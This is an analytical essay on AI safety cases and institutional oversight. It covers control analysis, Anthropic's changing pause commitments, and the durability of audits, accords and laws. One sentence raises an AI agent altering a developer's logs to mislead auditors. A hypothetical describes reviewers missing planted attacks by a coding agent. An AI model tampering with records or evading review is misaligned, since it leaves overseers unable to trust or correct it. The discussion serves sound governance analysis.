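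The cause of a visible harm can be hard to establish. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, believes that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata service in May. It may never be possible to say more about a single outage, but when there are many events, statisticians can compare groups. If 12 in 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot develop a problem, compared with 10 in 1,000 otherwise similar people, the chatbot may account for 2 of the 12 cases. Nobody can tell which two, so no report of an individual case would have named the chatbot as the cause.

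A safety indicator can improve while harm it does not measure grows. Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped in place when they met a situation they could not handle. Stopping reduces the risk of a crash, but a stationary taxi can block a fire engine or an ambulance. If a patient dies because the ambulance was late, the death does not appear in the taxi company's crash figures. The company's safety case therefore needs a claim about obstructing emergency services, with its own indicator, such as minutes of delay.

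Slow harms can be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a measurement. Suppose RobotCorp's reviewers gradually lose their skill because the coding agent does most of the work. Their detection rate for planted attacks starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point a month. With 50 planted attacks a month, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about three points, so no single month looks alarming. After a year the reviewers miss 17% of attacks, more than three times as many as before. A running score like the one for weekly incidents would detect the decline sooner, but only if RobotCorp tests the reviewers as well as the agent.

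Other harms take years to appear. If a harm shows up two years after people start using a product, and the number of users doubles every six months, sixteen times as many people will be using it by the time the first cases appear. Developers can look for earlier signs, or introduce the product in some places before others so that researchers can compare the two groups. The comparison works only while some similar people still don't have the product, and a popular AI service may reach nearly everyone before the harm appears.

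## Institutions and politics as part of what is assured

A landlord's tenants depend on more than the boiler for their safety. The law requires her to have it serviced every year, and the engineer who signs the form has enough other customers to be frank with her. If the council drops the rule, or the engineer starts working only for her, her safety case for next winter is weaker, even though the boiler burns as cleanly as before and no alarm goes off.

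Frontier developers need the same kinds of support. A claim that a model is safe enough to release may depend on outside auditors reporting bad news, a law staying in force, and the company not cutting its tests short when a rival launches. A developer can write these assumptions about people and organisations into the case as claims, with evidence and doubts, like any others.

### Control, feedback and missing arrows

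Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains accidents as failures of control. A part may break, but somebody or something should also have kept the system within safe limits and did not. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore suits organisations as well as machines. Leveson and John Thomas describe four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

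1. Name the losses to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what, by which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for ways in which each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to act, act when it does harm, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

Suppose the loss is serious harm from an AI model, and the hazard is a model in public use without adequate safeguards. A small control structure might look like this:

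| Controller | Controls | By | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Regulator | Setting its powers and budget | Annual reports, hearings |
| Regulator | Auditor | Licensing auditors, deciding what an audit covers | Audit reports |
| Regulator | Developer | Demanding changes, stopping a release | Safety cases, incident reports |
| Auditor | Developer | Publishing findings, refusing to sign | Test results, records, interviews |

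The regulator's power to stop a release could go wrong in each of the ways in step 3:

- The regulator does nothing, because the audit report is late.
- It stops every release, including an update that would have closed a security hole.
- It acts after the developer has let people download the model.
- It lifts the order when the developer promises a repair, before anyone has tested the repair.

Analysts then look for causes. The regulator may have acted late because its latest test results came from the previous model, so it underestimated the new one's capabilities. Or the legislature may have cut the regulator's budget, leaving nobody to read the results.

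The table also leaves out some of the influence that developers have over the bodies that oversee them. A developer that pays its auditor has some control over the auditor, and one that lobbies the legislature has some control over the regulator's powers. An official chart would show neither kind of influence, but both could explain why a regulator with ample legal powers doesn't use them.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, wants a warning sign for every assumption behind such an analysis. She borrows signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions from Assumption-Based Planning. A count of incidents would reveal little about whether the auditor is still independent, so someone has to watch the auditor too. The developer's safety case could include claims like these, with invented details:

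| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor would publish an unwelcome finding | It did so last year | The developer chooses which staff it may interview | Share of the auditor's income from this developer; requests refused |
| The audit law will stay in force until the case expires | The legislature passed it with support from both parties | A new majority wants to repeal it | Repeal bills; postponed start dates; the regulator's budget |
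| Competition will not cut testing short | The developer delayed its last release to finish a test | No rival was close behind at the time | Tests dropped or shortened before each release |

Evidence about institutions goes out of date quickly. If a law has a 10% chance each year of repeal or serious weakening, a safety case that needs the law for five years has only a 59% chance of keeping it intact for that long. The developer also can't treat the three claims as independent, because a single election could bring in a legislature that repeals the law, cuts the regulator's budget and encourages companies to race.

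### York's whole-system argument

STPA shows where control may fail, but someone still has to turn the findings into a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure that includes the people around a model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects technical claims with social and ethical ones, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and matching effort to risk.

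The whole case contains four smaller arguments:

- The ethics argument explains which trade-offs the developer has made and why the people affected, or regulators acting for them, can accept them.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the complete system, along with backups, monitoring and human oversight.
- An argument about a purpose-specific model covers its training data and tests for one job, such as spotting pedestrians.
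- An argument about a general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and guardrails, using evaluations, audits and red-teaming.

According to Habli and colleagues, work on frontier AI has concentrated almost entirely on the last kind of argument and has studied models apart from any particular setting. They use the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care to show why the arguments depend on each other. Doctors worry that the software may recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for this mistake in training, but they need the doctors to tell them how serious it is. Human oversight also depends on the hospital, because nurses who are afraid to contradict the software can't correct it.

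None of the four arguments specifically addresses whether a law will last or whether a rival will force the developer to rush. The ethics argument itself depends on the regulator that speaks for the public remaining independent of the developer. Such claims fit most naturally in the system argument, beside human oversight, because they also concern people who are supposed to step in.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew

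In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had, and no stopgap was adequate, the company would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete its weights. Anthropic would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

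A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this exception to the original policy, which allowed one only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

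Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote those recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training; withdraw the model or delete its weights if stopgaps fail | Explain in a public report why the benefits justify the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations |
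| Rivals are less careful | Start from high requirements and possibly lower them | Start from lower requirements and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI starts to automate AI research | Make a case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | Recommend that every developer make a strong safety argument, at a higher threshold |
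| New duties | | A Risk Report every three to six months; a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, but changed what it would do about more capable models.

The company still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for safety. Both promises apply only to models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, when the pressure to skip safeguards would be greatest.

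The conditions are also hard to meet. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong case, the chance that all four can is only 41%. A promise to delay that depends on having a lead also expires once a rival catches up. If that happens after six months and the safeguards need a year of work, the promise expires six months before they are finished.

### The assumptions that had failed

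When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that in 2023 it had expected its capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. Instead, its models reached a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

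| Assumption in 2023 | Position by February 2026 | What outsiders could have watched |
|---|---|---|
| Tests will show when a model has become dangerous | Models had come close to thresholds, but nobody could tell whether they had passed them | Length of the decisive trials compared with the time between models |
| Governments will act as the danger becomes clear | US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth | Binding federal safety rules |
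| Other developers will follow | Several had adopted similar frameworks, but Anthropic expected some to go ahead without strong safeguards | Rivals with the next level of safeguards in place |
| One company can meet the requirements | Anthropic had managed its current level at reasonable cost, but RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" | Progress towards the next level of security |

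Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Futurism quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

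The assumption about governments was optimistic from the start. Habli and colleagues recount that British industries mostly adopted safety cases only after disasters, from the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957 to the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Anthropic hoped that test results would move governments before a comparable disaster happened.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives his own view that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought. The old policy made the company work hard on resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and he doubts it would have achieved as much without such a policy. But the next level seemed to require security against government-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development,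 perhaps for years. Staff had to choose between long shots at meeting the requirement and gradual improvements that might never meet it.

He also thought the policy was distorting the company's assessment of risk. Williams and Freund explain that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a very costly pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. In STPA terms, the penalty damages the feedback the control depends on. This is a serious objection to any pledge that lets a company judge the test results that would require it to pause.

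Karnofsky had wanted the change for about a year before it happened. He also says that the poor outlook for regulation was not a recent discovery. Yet Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the pledge, in May 2025. Anyone who relied on the pledge after that could not see that the person who would lead the next rewrite already wanted to change it. A leading indicator based on published policy would have shown no sign of this until February 2026. Regularly asking the company's leaders whether they still expected to keep the promise, and under what conditions, might have revealed more.

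### The critics' reply

Some people had never believed the pledge. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* said that the company's safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause if safeguards fell behind. One commenter thought this might be technically true but did not expect Anthropic to pause and wait for its safeguards to become good enough. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have taken the policy for a firm commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

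Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were mostly negative at first. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts attention from the public and perhaps regulators, and a company may attract much less by publishing a report that admits a high risk and then releasing the model anyway. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have cost the company a great deal.

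They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

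On balance they came to see the new version more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only employees can use and explain why the company decided to go ahead. These are good reasons to prefer the new policy as a description of what Anthropic will do. But a better description doesn't make the world safer than it was under the old pledge, which might have worked, though nobody can now find out.

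Anthropic's old pledge to pause was always weak evidence for a safety case. The footnote was an undercutting defeater, an openly stated reason to doubt that the pledge showed Anthropic would pause. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. A government that decided in 2025 not to legislate because of the pledge would have needed to record both doubts.

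### What has changed since February

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026, as many times as in the previous 29 months. In April it stated more clearly that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, and the July text says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This gives outsiders some indication of the company's attitude, but no commitment they can hold it to.

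The definition of the main threshold has also changed. In February a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it added that a constant rate would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. For example, if other obstacles halved the pace of progress and AI tools brought it back to its original level, the model would not have crossed the threshold, even though the tools had become very powerful.

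Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and this example has none. But the same definition determines when the company must delay development for competitive reasons and when outsiders must review its Risk Reports. A technical change to the definition can therefore postpone all of these.

Outside reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Nobody involved in the review may have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The reviewers see almost everything in the report and may publish criticism.

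Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to the overall judgement of risk. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, which makes the process more independent. The timing is a weakness, because reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has already approved it.

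### How durable the present arrangements are

Developers now operate under a mixture of promises, contracts and laws:

| Arrangement | What keeps it in place | Who could end or weaken it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company's reputation and internal rules | Its board, after consulting the Trust | The company has already withdrawn its central promise |
| White House accord | The signatures of six companies and the president | Any signatory | No court can enforce it |
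| Embedded outside evaluators | Public promises and contracts | The developer, within the terms of the contract | The developer controls access |
| Illinois audits | State law | State legislators, Congress or the courts | They do not start until 2028 |
| EU enforcement powers | European law | The European Parliament and member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Officials may not use them |

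In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Once a company has set up a committee, a safety case could use the accord as evidence that it did so, but the accord would be poor evidence that the committee will survive a disagreement with the chief executive.

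Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can notice a skipped test long before a regulator reads about it. But OpenAI's November agreement still lets it control much of what Apollo can see, so the claim that Apollo would find a serious problem depends on the claim that OpenAI would not hide it from Apollo.

The Illinois audits will be required by law, so a company can't cancel them by itself. But they are still more than a year away, so a two-year safety case written in December 2026 would have no support from them for its first year. Legislators could also postpone or narrow the audits before the first one takes place. The EU has already delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more.

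The EU's powers over general-purpose models did start on time, in August 2026. The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers in the table, and among the hardest to repeal. Having them does not mean the Commission will use them, though. Early signs of what it will do include how many specialist staff it hires, how often it asks for documents and how it responds when a developer refuses.

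The evaluators' contracts let people see inside a company but are easy to end, while European law is hard to change but depends on officials in Brussels understanding models that they did not build. A developer would do better to rely on both than on the law alone, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. Competitive pressure could weaken both, because a company that is falling behind has reason to restrict its evaluators, leave the accord and lobby for weaker laws all at once.

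Even an honest and independent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if an AI agent has altered the developer's logs. Barrett and colleagues include such attacks on oversight mechanisms among the ways harm can occur.

### Reviews fixed in advance

Institutions can change for good reasons, and some regulators plan for it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, surveyed American environmental, health and safety rules. They define planned adaptation as a programme in which the regulator commits in advance to reviewing a rule and arranges for someone to produce the knowledge the review will need. They found few programmes that did both.

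Their main example is air pollution. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. When the agency first limited fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the evidence. Congress funded more research. An independent institute reanalysed the most important studies and broadly confirmed their findings. The agency then tightened the daily limit in 2006.

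That was nine years later, so writing a date into law does not guarantee that officials will meet it. But the law gave campaigners a deadline they could enforce in court, and the research gave the agency evidence to act on. Aviation is another example. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate agency writes the rules, so the investigators have no rules of their own to defend.

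Anthropic has adopted parts of this. It publishes Risk Reports at regular intervals, and it supported the laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people make biological weapons. But it can rewrite the policy at any time, so outsiders can't tell in advance when a commitment will come up for review. The trial also shows that research on an AI model may be out of date before it is finished. Air regulators did not have this difficulty, because fine particles were the same pollutant in 2006 as in 1997 and nine years of research still applied to them.

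A regulator could respond by reviewing the rules more often and funding studies whose results carry over from one model to the next, such as studies of how much practical help a beginner needs to grow a virus. It could also decide beforehand that the existing rules stay in force if the evidence is unclear on the review date, so that delay does not favour whoever wants weaker rules.

### Whether flexible rules survive pressure

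Karnofsky thinks AI changes too quickly for rigid promises. He warns that a company may spend heavily to obey the letter of a commitment that no longer reduces much risk, and that staff and the public may then turn against safety work in general. People who distrust companies reply that a flexible rule lets companies talk themselves into whatever is profitable.

Nuclear regulators face the same disagreement. In November 2025 a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review*. The review found that overlapping regulators and excessive caution had made new plants slow and very expensive to build. It proposed that a single body lead decisions and that the cost of a measure be more closely matched to the risk it removes. On this view, a rule that costs a great deal and prevents almost no harm no longer serves its purpose, and it may even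 do harm if it keeps older, dirtier power stations running.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes the other side in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). She argues that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to supply electricity for AI. In May 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Such a deadline doesn't lower any safety standard on paper, but if the evidence takes two years to gather, the regulator has to either refuse a plant the president wants or approve it without the evidence.

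Barrett and colleagues cite Fingleton when they warn that safety cases risk becoming disconnected from the understanding that engineers and officials need, and Khlaaf when they warn that a faster pace reduces scrutiny. The two complaints are compatible, because a ten-thousand-page case that no one understands makes nobody safer, and cutting the time for review will not help anyone understand it.

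Both sides can cite Anthropic's own record. In 2024 the company admitted completing some evaluations three days late and lengthened the interval between them from three months to six. Its explanation, that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, is plausible. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its new security level had to stop, and activated that level the same month. A critical post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), appeared at about that time.

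Some revisions strengthened the company's commitments, adding thresholds for AI research and biological weapons and later giving the Trust more power over reviews. But several revisions loosened a commitment when it had become difficult to meet, and many of the improvements concerned reporting and oversight, which demand less of the company than a pause does. Each change had a reasonable explanation, so someone who judged them one at a time could have approved all of them without noticing the trend toward looser commitments.

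It helps to ask what new information led to a change. When the Environment Agency halved its estimate of lost habitat on the Thames, it had learned something about the hazard. Anthropic's three reasons for version 3.0 of its policy were unclear tests, an unfavourable political climate and requirements that it could not meet alone. These are reasons to think that the old policy would not have worked, but they are not evidence that advanced models are less dangerous than the company thought in 2023.

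Karnofsky could fairly answer that an ineffective rule is worth replacing even if the danger is the same. In that case, the safety conclusion should weaken along with the rule. Anthropic did weaken its stated conclusion, and now says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of the most advanced models. Its plans have changed much less than its claims, because outside the two competitive situations it may train and release such a model without the safeguards it recommends to everyone else.
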